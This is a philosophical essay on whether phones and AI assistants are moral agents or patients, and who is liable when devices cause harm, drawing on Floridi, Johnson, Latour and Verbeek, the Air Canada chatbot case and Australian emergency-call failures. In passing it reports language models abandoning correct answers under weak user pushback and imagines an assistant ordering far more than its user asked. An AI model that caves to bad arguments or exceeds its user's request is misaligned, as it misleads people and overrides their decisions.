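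His complaint about the moral sense is more persuasive. Johnson holds that human decisions are free because prior causes don't determine them, a view of freedom that many philosophers reject. If moral agency required this kind of freedom, nobody could say whether a phone or its owner had it until philosophers had settled the debate about free will. Calling a machine "autonomous" also makes it easy to slide into calling it "responsible". Tollon imagines a military drone that flies to a programmed location and carries out a strike by itself. The people there turn out to be civilians. The drone acted without human control after take-off, but nobody would hold it responsible, because the mistake was made by humans.

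Tollon mentions less demanding ideas of autonomy, such as governing oneself or acting without coercion, but leaves it to others to develop one. If we dropped the autonomy requirement, the basic phone and the learning phone would still not be moral agents, because neither has any moral concepts. But we would lose Gudmunsen's main reason for excluding the assistant. We could exclude it only by showing that it doesn't know right from wrong, even though it can talk as if it did.

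### Do correct answers show understanding?

Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) suggested a Moral Turing Test as a way to avoid arguing about definitions. An interrogator discusses morality in writing with a person and a machine. The machine is a moral agent by this criterion if interrogators can't tell which is which more often than chance.

Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, objected that computers process data without understanding what the data mean. He thinks understanding a moral situation takes a background that people get from having bodies and living in the world with others. He may be right, but his objection applies to any answer a computer could give, so we can't use it to distinguish a system that understands a little from one that understands nothing.

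Semler's thesis uses a more helpful standard from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why and give one in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reason and the reason from the verdict, including in new cases that are similar but not identical. Suppose an assistant tells the diner not to read her sister's messages because her sister expects them to be private. If the assistant understands this, it should apply the same reason to her sister's diary but not to the shopping list on her fridge. Semler reports that language models often did badly on problems that differed from their training data. In one experiment she cites, models abandoned correct answers when a user pushed back with a bad argument.

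Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested several parts of moral reasoning separately. They gave six language models 12 short moral stories from earlier research. They had 22 people answer questions about some of the stories, and chose the best human answer for each one. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers, judging which was better at picking out the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and saying what further information would help.

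No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did significantly better on four. Its advantage in picking out relevant features was 0.33 on the researchers' scale, which means it would beat the human answer about 58% of the time. But the stories contained few morally irrelevant details, and the models might have seen them in training. So the researchers wrote 12 new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these, several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts.

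A year later, the same group reported a more optimistic result with eight newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 stories written by another language model. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a story, then asked again after adding an unrelated anecdote, irrelevant details or an old chat. The models often listed more or fewer features the second time, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same, as measured by a program that scores text similarity.

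The 2026 study doesn't overturn the 2025 one, because it compared each model with itself, not with people as the earlier study did. A model that never noticed whether anyone had consented would overlook consent in both versions of a story and still score well for stability. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models do well on plain stories to address this. If that evidence is sound, the newer models have something close to Himma's third ability, at least when asked for a list.

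*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to identify and weigh what matters morally, from moral agency, which requires acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. It treats the models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence, even though their answers can sometimes seem appropriate. Good answers are harder to interpret, because a model trained on a great deal of moral writing may be producing them from memory.

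The order for the walnut cake would be a more direct test. An engineer could repeat it many times, changing only the message on the diner's phone. In one version a guest has a severe allergy, in another he just dislikes walnuts, and in a third the allergic guest has cancelled. If the assistant gave a warning only in the first version, it would have noticed a morally important fact without being asked and changed its behavior in response. Noticing such facts and acting on them are two of the three parts of Semler's responsiveness to moral reasons.

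The remaining part is counting the danger to the guest as a reason. The assistant might have given the warning only because it learned that people like warnings. To test this, the engineer could have the diner reply that she knows about the guest's allergy, doesn't care and wants the cake anyway. An assistant that only tried to please her would order it. But one that refused might have learned in training that people rate such refusals highly, so the engineer would have to study what happens inside the model to find out why it refused.

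## How a device can matter morally without being a moral agent

Many phones have a setting that silences messages while their owner drives. Suppose one version holds back incoming messages when the phone connects to the car, and sends each sender an automatic reply saying that the owner is driving. A sender who replies "urgent" gets through. A driver who switched the setting on months ago is driving home, a forty-minute trip. A friend sends her a joke, and her son's school sends a message that he is ill and needs someone to collect him. The school's message comes from an automatic system that can't reply "urgent", so the phone holds back both messages until she parks.

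The setting may have prevented an accident, because the driver would have read the joke at 60 miles an hour, but it also left a sick boy waiting. It follows fixed rules, so it isn't a moral agent even on Floridi's account, let alone on the standard one. Philosophers of technology have suggested several other ways to describe what such a device contributes.

### From neutral tools to moral entities

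The simplest suggestion is that the device contributes nothing moral. *The Ethics of Artifacts*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, calls this the common-sense view, on which artefacts are neutral means to an end. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a version of it in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. On his view, morality is in people, and things only help them carry out their decisions. If a driver decides not to read messages at the wheel, a phone setting only helps her stick to that decision.

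This describes the joke well but the school's message less well, because nobody decided that the driver should hear about her son forty minutes late.

James Moor, who ranks ethical agents in four grades, gives machines slightly more credit. Every phone belongs in the lowest grade, the ethical impact agent, as the digital watch did. The second grade, the implicit ethical agent, covers machines designed to behave safely or honestly, such as a cash machine or an aircraft's autopilot. The driving setting belongs here because its engineers designed it to prevent crashes. Explicit ethical agents work out what to do from some representation of ethical rules, and a phone's assistant might be a candidate. Full ethical agents, such as adult human beings, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor calls all four "agents", but he classifies machines in the two lower grades by their effects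 and design, and someone who thinks phones are neutral tools could do the same.

Johnson makes a stronger claim in *Computer systems*. She lists five conditions that behaviour must meet, on the usual theory of action, before anyone can judge it morally, and she thinks computers can meet all but the first. There must be an agent with mental states, including an intention to act; the agent must do something outwardly; the mental states must cause what it does; the behaviour must have an effect; and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. The phone's internal states cause it to hold back the school's message, and this affects the boy, but the phone doesn't intend to do anything.

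She concludes that computers are not moral agents and never will be, but she still calls them moral entities because they differ from natural objects such as rocks. A rock behaves as it does because of its natural composition, while a computer is "poised to behave in certain ways" because somebody wanted it to be, and it continues to serve its designers' purpose in situations they never see.

Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child. But the designers' intentions explain why the mine explodes under any sufficient weight, and the soldiers' intentions explain why it is in that field. Johnson says that designer, artefact and user all contribute to the action, and that a moral assessment should include each of them. With the driving setting, the engineers decided that only a reply of "urgent" would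 get a message through, the driver turned the setting on, and the phone applied the rule to a sender the engineers had probably not thought about.

Johnson doesn't think learning changes this. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice, until its makers no longer know exactly how it works. She thinks this shows only that the people who wrote and launched it took a risk with something they didn't fully understand. She would say the same about the learning phone's call filter, whereas Floridi thinks learning can turn a device into an agent.

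### People and things acting together

Bruno Latour goes much further than Johnson. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* explains that he counts anything that makes some difference to a state of affairs as an agent. This can be a person, a microbe or a door spring, and he often calls it an actant. His definition is close to the minimal definition of an agent, but he uses it to argue that things help keep people moral.

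Brey explains the argument with a speed limit. A police officer can slow drivers down by waving at them, a sign by displaying the limit, and a speed bump by making it likely that driving fast will damage their suspension. Latour would say that all three carry the same "program of action", which is roughly that cars on this street go no faster than 30 miles an hour. In another of his examples, a driver puts on a seat belt because a light keeps flashing. Latour credits this to "I, plus the car, plus the dozens of patented engineers, plus the police".

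A phone setting that blocks messages while the car is moving, a passenger who takes the phone away and a law that fines people for texting at the wheel all carry the program "if the car is moving, the driver reads no messages". On Latour's view, each of them is an actant, and so is the driver.

Treating people and things alike in this way is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position", according to the sociologist John Law, who works in the same tradition and whom Barbetta quotes in *Is My Car Evil?*. It doesn't mean that we should treat people like machines. But, as Barbetta points out, the approach also doesn't tell us what is good, or whose interests count. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* makes the related complaint that Latour and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek end up equating the influence of technology with ethics. A setting that silenced messages from the driver's trade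 union would shape her behaviour as effectively as one that silences jokes, but we would still want to know whether it should.

Verbeek borrows a good deal from Latour but rejects his symmetry between people and things. His theory of mediation describes how technologies shape the way people see the world and act in it. His main example, in Kroes and Verbeek's collection, is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents an unborn child as a possible patient, through measurements that indicate disease. It gives parents a decision to make without forcing anyone to have an abortion, and parents who refuse the scan have also made a decision.

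Before phones had a setting to silence messages while driving, reading one at the wheel was usually a moment's weakness. Now a driver can remove the temptation before she sets off, so she might also have to answer for leaving the setting off. She has a new responsibility because the feature exists, whether or not she ever uses it.

Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and things, and he reinterprets "intentionality" and "freedom" to support this view. He says that artefacts have a kind of intentionality, a word that comes from the Latin *intendere* (to direct), because they direct what people do and notice. By "freedom" he means a person's ability to relate to the things that influence her, rather than the absence of such influences. The driver is free in this sense if she understands what the setting does and decides how to live with it, but Verbeek accepts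 that the phone itself is not free.

### Moral factors and action schemes

Brey uses the term "moral factor" to describe the moral roles of artefacts without calling them agents. A moral factor is anything that helps determine a moral outcome or how someone behaves morally. People, artefacts, animals and natural objects can all be moral factors.

A factor is positive or negative relative to some moral principle, and it is intentional or accidental depending on whether somebody meant it to have that effect. It may influence what people do or contribute directly to an outcome. The setting is a positive, intentional factor relative to the principle that people should drive safely, and it works by influencing the driver's behaviour. That afternoon, it was also a negative, accidental factor relative to the principle that parents should look after a sick child. Brey can therefore say that the same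 feature did both good and harm, which is harder if one has to decide whether the phone is a good or bad tool.

He also recommends examining the whole arrangement a device belongs to. To judge whether security cameras respect people's privacy, he would look at the cameras and their software, but also at the operators, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens. In the case of the sick boy, this means looking at the school's messaging system, which can't reply, and at the office staff, who didn't telephone. The easiest way to prevent a repetition may not involve the phone.

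In Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers define an action scheme as the repertoire of possible actions available to someone in a given situation, each with a certain attractiveness. An artefact can add or remove actions, or make them more or less attractive. A speed bump makes driving fast less attractive without preventing it, though how much less depends on the driver. Illies and Meijers imagine a doctor who has quarrelled with her husband and might welcome the chance to ruin his expensive car by speeding over the bump.

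Before the driver had the setting, she could read a message while driving, ignore it or pull over. She can still read one while driving, but having to switch the setting off first makes that option less attractive. She can also now drive without hearing the phone at all. Her friend can now reply "urgent", but the school's system can't. Illies and Meijers add that an option someone doesn't know about is not part of that person's action scheme. The setting would have changed nothing for the driver if she had never found it in the phone's menus.

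In traditional ethics, we judge what the driver did, given her options. Illies and Meijers also want to judge whether her repertoire of options was good enough, and that question is mainly for the people who design phones.

### A mountain that blocks the signal

These descriptions overlap so much that it can be hard to see what people disagree about. Changing the cause is one way to find out. Suppose the driver has switched the setting off, but a mountain blocks her phone's signal for the same forty minutes. She again misses the joke and the message from the school.

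| View | The setting | The mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tool | A means to the driver's ends | An obstacle |
| Moor | Implicit ethical agent | Not a machine, so not on the scale |
| Johnson | Moral entity | Not a moral entity |
| Latour | Actant | Actant |
| Verbeek | Mediates what the driver does and notices | Disputed |
| Brey | Moral factor, intentional as regards road safety | Moral factor, accidental |
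| Illies and Meijers | Changes the driver's options | Changes the driver's options |

Much of the disagreement over the setting is about words. "Ethical impact agent", "actant" and "moral factor" all describe the setting as having made a difference to something that matters. An engineer could swap one term for another without changing what she planned to build. Some of the people who coined the terms acknowledge this. Brey reports that Thomas Powers and Johnson had "practical reasons" for calling artefacts agents in an earlier paper, and he himself thinks we should judge such terms by how useful they are.

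But the choice of words can have consequences. *Moral zombies* quotes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who says that some words for machines act as "linguistic Trojan horses" that bring in human concepts where they don't belong. Brey prefers "factor" to "agent" for a similar reason. We can argue with a person who is about to do wrong, but we can change what a speed bump does only by rebuilding or removing it. Calling both of them "agents" may make us overlook that difference.

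The mountain example shows a substantive disagreement between Johnson and Latour. For Johnson, the setting differs morally from the mountain because people designed it and could have designed it otherwise. Latour's definition treats the two alike. Johnson's view seems more helpful for deciding what to do next, since it directs us to people who could change the rule about "urgent". Brey includes the mountain and still marks the difference, which is a good reason to prefer his vocabulary to Latour's.

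Verbeek says that binoculars and thermometers have a share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. In Selinger's symposium on Verbeek's work, *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, the philosopher Martin Peterson replies that climbing the Matterhorn also shapes new experiences. He rewrites a passage of Verbeek's with "mountains" in place of "technologies" to show that it reads just as well. Peterson accepts that artefacts, unlike mountains, have a history of human intentions behind them, but he objects that Verbeek's criterion does not include this history.

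Verbeek answers that a history of intentions would not explain enough. Nobody developed ultrasound to change how people decide about abortion, yet it did. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about the mountain, which may also affect people in ways nobody planned.

### Peterson and Spahn on neutrality

In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) break Verbeek's argument that moral agency is spread over people and artefacts into three premises, and they reject all three. The premises are that technologies actively shape people's lives, that people and technologies no longer exist separately, and that technologies have intentionality.

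They agree that technologies affect people, often in unforeseen ways, but deny that technologies are active. In their view, the active party is whoever decides to make or sell the technology. The claim that technologies don't exist separately from people is false if taken literally, because a solar-powered satellite would keep running for decades after the last human died. If the claim means only that technology influences our beliefs, it doesn't show that the two are inseparable, since the Pope also influences many people's beliefs and still exists separately from them.

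Verbeek argues that a fountain pen and a word processor each have an intentionality because they promote particular kinds of use. In an example he takes from the philosopher Don Ihde, people write slowly with a fountain pen and so have time to think about each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to go back and change things. Peterson and Spahn compare these tools to a man-made path through an Alpine valley. The path also promotes a particular kind of use, because people tend to walk along it, but nobody would say that it has intentions.

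Other critics object to inferring that a part has moral agency because the combination does. In Selinger's symposium, Ibo van de Poel points out that a part need not share the properties of the whole. He can think, but it doesn't follow that his leg can. So even if the driver and her phone together had moral agency, the phone might have none. Illies and Meijers doubt that even the combination has moral agency, and note that we don't imprison a murderer's pistol with him.

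Verbeek replies that his critics are attacking a claim he doesn't make. He agrees that things are not moral agents by themselves, but he says that people aren't either. He also denies that his view frees anyone from responsibility. If designers recognise that a device will influence how people decide, they can take responsibility for that influence, and so can users.

The replies clear up part of the misunderstanding, but they also weaken the claim. Even if a sonata belongs to both the violinist and her violin, only the violinist practised, and only she could play badly on purpose. If Verbeek means that people's moral decisions depend on the things around them, few of his critics would disagree. If he means that the driver is not a moral agent until she has a phone or some other device, he needs an argument that she couldn't keep or break a promise without one.

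Van de Poel thinks the debate wrongly assumes that a computer must either be a moral agent or have no moral importance, and he quotes Johnson in support. Laws and social structures shape behaviour and can be just or unjust, but people don't consider a tax law a moral agent.

Peterson and Spahn defend what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artefacts are never moral agents and are never morally responsible for their effects. They reject the Strong Neutrality Thesis, which adds that artefacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action. Their counterexample is a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase. Ten million people die if the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, and nothing happens if it doesn't. The bomb's presence therefore affects whether pressing the button was wrong, at least for anyone who thinks consequences matter at all.

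The driving setting works similarly. Suppose the friend knew the driver was on the motorway when she sent the joke. Sending it was harmless if the setting was on but risked a crash if the setting was off. So the phone can affect how we judge what the friend did, and Peterson and Spahn can say so while still calling the phone neutral.

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) argues that artefacts are not value-neutral because they make some actions more likely in given circumstances and we have reason to value this. Peterson and Spahn don't deny that a phone makes some actions more likely, but they disagree with Klenk about whether the value is in the phone or only in what people do with it. An engineer deciding how a phone setting should work could ignore this question.

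Peterson and Spahn's dispute with Illies and Meijers has more substance, because it concerns options that nobody takes. Illies and Meijers suggest that one situation is morally better than another if it gives people a good option that the other lacks. Peterson and Spahn imagine that engineers invent a source of safe, clean and almost unlimited energy that we somehow know nobody will ever use. They find it implausible that the invention has made anything better. They would presumably say the same about a driving setting that every owner leaves switched off.

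The example is persuasive largely because we are asked to assume we know that nobody will use the invention. Designers never know this. If even one driver in ten would use the setting, it would probably prevent some accidents, which is a good reason to provide it. Peterson and Spahn allow for this. They say that creating morally attractive options is praiseworthy and that such options can be valuable as a means to good actions, but they deny that the options have moral value apart from that. Illies and Meijers could reply that people may care about having a choice even if they don't use it, but this applies better to the right to vote than to a menu on a phone.

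Peterson and Spahn also object that a set of actions isn't the kind of thing that can be good or bad, just as the set of books in a library has no colour even if every book is green. In Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Illies and Meijers answer that they meant "set" in the everyday sense. An action scheme is a list of what someone can do, and they don't claim that it exists in addition to the person and her options. This seems to meet the objection, since we often say that someone had no good options without implying that her options are a separate object.

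### A phone as part of its owner's mind

On all these views, the phone is something outside the driver that affects her. Andy Clark and David Chalmers suggested in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind.

Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If we say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, we should say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. On this view, the notebook is part of what makes it true that he had the belief.

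A source of information has to meet several conditions to count. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds in it, and wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. A phone's contact list meets these conditions fairly well for someone who no longer knows any telephone numbers. A web page that the phone's owner has never seen fails the last condition, even if the phone could find it.

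Clark and Chalmers note that, if their extended-mind view is right, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally in the same way as interfering with the person. Suppose a thief takes Otto's phone, which now holds all his notes, and wipes it. The law would probably treat this mainly as a loss of property, but on the extended-mind view it is closer to giving Otto amnesia.

Critics object that using a thing to think with doesn't make it part of the mind, just as a pianist's piano isn't part of her hands. Wiping Otto's phone wrongs him whether or not they are right. Stealing a wheelchair can be much worse than stealing a bicycle of the same price because of what the owner can no longer do, even if the wheelchair isn't part of the owner's body. The extended-mind view offers one explanation of why wiping the phone is so serious, but a simpler one is that Otto can no longer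 do what he needed the phone for.

The view also doesn't make the phone an agent. Even if the contact list is part of the driver's memory, it is no more an agent than the part of her brain that stores faces, for the same reason that van de Poel's leg can't think. And the notes matter here more than the device. If Otto's notes are backed up and he gets a new phone the same day, he has lost hardly anything he would count as part of himself.

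Pellegrino and Garasic think a mind could consist entirely of gadgets. If so, that mind might have interests of its own, and damaging the gadgets could wrong the mind itself, and not only their owner.

### Does acting give a device a claim to concern?

Nobody has yet given a reason to care about a phone for its own sake. Acting in the minimal sense doesn't seem to be one, even though the beings we care about most are agents. An alarm clock acts every morning, and nobody supposes that it matters for its own sake. Acting also seems unnecessary for being a moral patient, which is something that does matter for its own sake. A newborn baby can do very little, and we care about babies at least as much as about adults. A dog that can't move still matters, because it can be in pain.

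Floridi's information ethics makes agency irrelevant in another way. He proposes that everything that exists, described as an informational object, has some minimal worth and a claim not to be damaged or destroyed for no reason. Almost any human need overrides this claim. This proposal is why he and Sanders wanted to allow for evil done to data. A phone has this minimal worth whichever programs it runs, and so do a rock, a receipt and the friend's joke.

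The view does capture the feeling that something is wrong with smashing a working phone for fun, even one's own. But other things could also explain that feeling, such as the waste of materials or what the act suggests about the person. The view is also hard to apply. Replacing an old contact list with a corrected one destroys one informational object and creates another, and we need to know what the list is for before we can say whether that is an improvement. Once we know that, the interests of the phone's owner seem enough to explain the verdict, without appealing to the list's own worth.

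In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues set a much higher standard. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that either feature might be enough to make a system a moral patient. By robust agency they mean, roughly, the ability to pursue goals through something like one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. They don't claim that any existing system definitely has interests, but they recommend that AI companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for relevant features and prepare policies for treating those systems appropriately.

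Nothing in the basic phone, including the driving setting, has either feature. The learning phone's keyboard changes with experience, but that is far from having desires. On this approach, neither phone has any claim to moral concern, whereas on Floridi's view each has a small one.

Whether a phone with an assistant matters morally in its own right depends on open questions, such as whether the assistant has intentions of its own and whether a system can have interests without feeling anything. Some philosophers think a being with desires can be better or worse off even if it is never conscious, because its desires can be satisfied or frustrated. Others think nothing can go well or badly for a thing that feels nothing. If they are right, even robust agency would not be enough.

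Even if a phone's assistant had interests, they might not give anyone a reason to be careful with the phone. Much of the assistant's work may happen on a company's servers, where the same model answers requests from many other people. Destroying the phone would then end one person's access to the model without changing the model itself. Anyone worried about the model's welfare would have to look at how the company trains and runs it.

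## Who is held responsible when a device does harm

If a phone's assistant orders twelve coffees for a diner who asked for two, the café's owner needs to know who will pay, but not whether the assistant is an agent. Courts and regulators have to settle such questions whether or not philosophers agree about agency. Their decisions can't prove a theory of agency, but they show how much theory people need once somebody has lost money or an emergency call has failed.

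### Contracts that nobody has read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states to adopt, has a section on automated transactions. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, says that every state except New York has adopted the Act. The guide treats the Act and the federal E-SIGN Act as part of the established framework for deciding whether a purchase that an AI tool makes for its user is enforceable.

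The state laws call the program an "electronic agent". Iowa's version, *Electronic Transactions*, defines this as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" used independently to initiate an action, among other things. The wording is close to the minimal definitions that computer scientists use. It mentions no beliefs, intentions or learning, so it could cover both a program that sends orders every Monday and an assistant that navigates a taxi app.

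The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000) allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents did or looked at the terms. Suppose the diner's assistant books a ride through a taxi company's software while nobody at the company is awake, and the diner never sees the terms. The diner and the company can still have a contract. The programs are not parties to it, only agents of the parties, so the company can claim the fare from the diner but not from her assistant.

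A person can also make a contract directly with a program, for instance by tapping "Buy" in a ticket app. The Michigan law covers a person who does something she is free to refuse to do, and who knows or has reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the deal. The law has no matching condition about what the program knew.

So the diner can't get out of paying for twelve coffees just by pointing out that she never looked at the order. She may not have to pay for all twelve, though, because the model law deals separately with the effect of errors. The legislators used the thin sense of "agent" to decide when a *person* has an obligation, whereas the argument about the tip used it to conclude that the phone was a moral agent.

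### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after the trip.

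Moffatt bought two tickets, applied well within the 90 days, and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree, so Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". This wording is his, so the airline may not have meant to claim that much.

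Rivers rejected the argument. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether a customer got that information from the chatbot or from an ordinary page.

To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of these elements depends on whether a chatbot understood a question. The airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also thought it was reasonable to trust the chatbot, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is less reliable than another.

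Floridi might ask whether the chatbot was adaptable, and so whether it could be accountable for the wrong answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so Rivers decided the case without knowing whether it was adaptable.

The airline would probably still have been held responsible if the chatbot had been a full moral agent. Employees are moral agents, and a company is generally responsible for what they tell customers in the course of their work. If a call centre employee had given Moffatt the same advice, the employee would also have been to blame, but the airline would have been just as responsible.

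Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of earlier law, which had focused on people's liability for automated tools they programmed in advance. The decision is weak evidence of what a higher court would say about a more capable assistant, because an employee represented the airline, which gave no reasons for its main argument and did not submit the contract terms it relied on.

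Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the two tickets listed in the decision cost $1,640.36 together, but the calculation uses $1,630.36. Even if the wrong total came from a calculator, the mistake would still be the tribunal's to correct.

### Phones that could not reach Triple Zero

On 13 November 2025, a person from Sydney died after a phone failed to call Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. TPG Telecom, the network company, blamed outdated software on a Samsung phone, according to SBS's *Person dies after triple-zero call failure, TPG confirms, sparking investigation*. The company's chief executive disclosed another death, in Wentworth Falls in the Blue Mountains, at a Senate hearing covered in SBS's *TPG reveals second possible fatality linked to triple-zero failure*. The Nightly's *TPG Telecom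 triple-0 tragedy* dates that death to 24 September. A failed call does not prove that a successful one would have saved the caller, and TPG described the second death only as possibly linked to the fault.

A phone whose own network is down can normally make an emergency call over another company's network. iTnews' *ACMA tries to source unfixable Samsung handsets* explains that the built-in software of the faulty phones tied them to Vodafone's 3G network, which no longer existed. If neither Telstra's nor Optus's network could carry the call, the phone could not switch correctly to the 4G network that TPG runs under the Vodafone name. About 72 Samsung models had trouble with emergency calls. New software could apparently fix 60 of them, but nobody could update the other 12.

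These phones failed at a basic phone function. They followed a fixed rule about which network to use, and the rule became dangerous when a company switched that network off. The phones had learned nothing, and no owner had trained them to do the wrong thing.

On 17 November, TPG told the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), about the Sydney death, and ACMA announced that it would look for breaches of the Triple Zero rules. *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), published by ACMA, lists one investigation from 8 October, concerning a Vodafone customer in Wentworth Falls who couldn't call Triple Zero, and another from 20 November, concerning a TPG customer in Ingleburn. In both, ACMA investigated whether network companies had complied with the rules.

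Those rules date from 2024, when Telstra and Optus were also closing their 3G networks. According to ACMA's *New telco rules to support continued access to Triple Zero* (2024), the companies must identify phones that can't reach Triple Zero, warn the customers who own them, stop providing service to those phones, and help the customers find a cheap or free replacement. A company blocks a phone 28 to 35 days after first contacting the customer if she has not updated it, according to iTnews' *TPG Telecom reports triple zero death linked to Samsung handset*. TPG said it had warned owners of the affected phones as recently as 7 November, six days before the death in Sydney.

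Owners could update most of the Samsung models, and the companies had to cut off the rest. Floridi recommends a similar staged treatment for harmful artificial agents, although by his own account these phones are not agents.

The burden of blocking a phone falls on its owner, although all she did was keep an old one. This is presumably why the companies have to help her replace it.

It can be hard to tell whether the phone was at fault. ACMA has since revised the blocking rules. According to Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero*, it did so because testing and experience had shown that some affected phones could be fixed, and that a temporary network problem might be the only reason others failed to connect. Anyone who looked only at the phone during a network problem would blame the phone for the network's fault.

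Optus's outage of 18 September 2025 was a failure of that second kind, and it led to the most serious legal action. ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court in July, alleging that on 1,005 occasions the company failed to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls. The court can impose up to $250,000 for each contravention, so the theoretical maximum is about $251 million. ACMA had already used a new power to make Optus hand over its outage procedures and its records of testing before system changes. Subsidiaries of the same group had paid more than $12 million in penalties over a 2023 outage.

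People disagreed about who should have prevented the handset failures. TPG pointed to Samsung's software on the phone, while ACMA stressed the network companies' duty to find such phones and tell customers about them. The companies told iTnews that ACMA had repeatedly refused to publish its register of compliant phones, though they had pressed it to. Nobody suggested holding the phone itself responsible. A new technical standard moves some of the burden to the stage before phones are sold. Telecompaper's *Australia updates mobile phone standards to strengthen triple zero access* reports that from 4 December 2026, mobile phones supplied in Australia will have to meet newer industry standards on emergency calls, and manufacturers and importers will have to keep more extensive compliance records.

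### Acting for a client

Emergency calls are fairly simple to regulate because everyone agrees on what the phone should do. It is harder to say what a software assistant should do when it runs errands for someone. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers suggest thinking of it as something like a lawyer or a stockbroker. Johnson calls computers moral entities and denies that they are moral agents in the usual sense. But she and Powers point out that debates about moral agency usually assume an agent who pursues her own interests within moral limits, whereas a stockbroker at work pursues her client's interests. They call this surrogate agency and think it is a good model for programs that people use to get things done.

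A client authorises a broker to do a certain range of things, gives her information and expects her to stay within limits. The diner who asks for two coffees also gives the assistant a task, some information and a limit. On this model, ordering twelve is a fault because it exceeds what this client asked for, even though there is nothing wrong with ordering twelve coffees in general.

The comparison with human surrogates is also relevant to the complaint that an assistant can't be an agent because its goals come from somebody else. A broker's goals at work come from her clients, and she is certainly an agent. But Johnson and Powers note that human surrogates have a personal interest in fulfilling their role. The broker took on her clients' goals for reasons of her own, perhaps because she is proud of her work or needs the money. Unless the assistant has some interest of this kind, the comparison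 doesn't answer the complaint.

The most obvious difference is that a client can sue a broker who is careless or exceeds her authority, and a court can find the broker liable, whereas suing the assistant would be pointless. Johnson and Powers conclude that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts the agents into operation. The Australian standard for emergency calls is such a standard for one narrow task. A standard for assistants might require them to ask before ordering more than the user mentioned, or before spending over some limit.

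Information raises another difficulty. A broker often has a duty to find out what she needs to know and keep it up to date. Whether a program has the right information depends on how its makers designed it and what its user has told it. Suppose the diner has moved house and the assistant sends the taxi to her old address. The company might say she should have changed the address in her settings, and she might say the assistant could have read about the move in her email. Johnson and Powers also ask whether a program can "know" when to give information about its client to a government or a marketing company. A lawyer must follow professional rules about this and can lose her licence for breaking them.

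| | Stockbroker | Phone's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Her client | Its user, in a way that its makers chose |
| Keeps information up to date | Often her own duty | Depends on the program and the user |
| Has an interest in doing the job well | Yes | No clear sign of one |
| Whom the client can sue | The broker, and perhaps her firm | Perhaps the company, not the assistant |

Applying the model to the morality of computers raises a deeper problem. Johnson and Powers ask whether an agent who acts for a client is free of moral responsibility for the result. A human agent plainly is not. A lawyer who forges a will because her client wants her to has done wrong. We can expect her to refuse because she was a moral agent before she became a lawyer, and she remains one when a client asks too much of her. The rules of a role add to ordinary morality. If a user asked for something terrible,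 an assistant that had only the role would have only the limits its makers had built in to fall back on.

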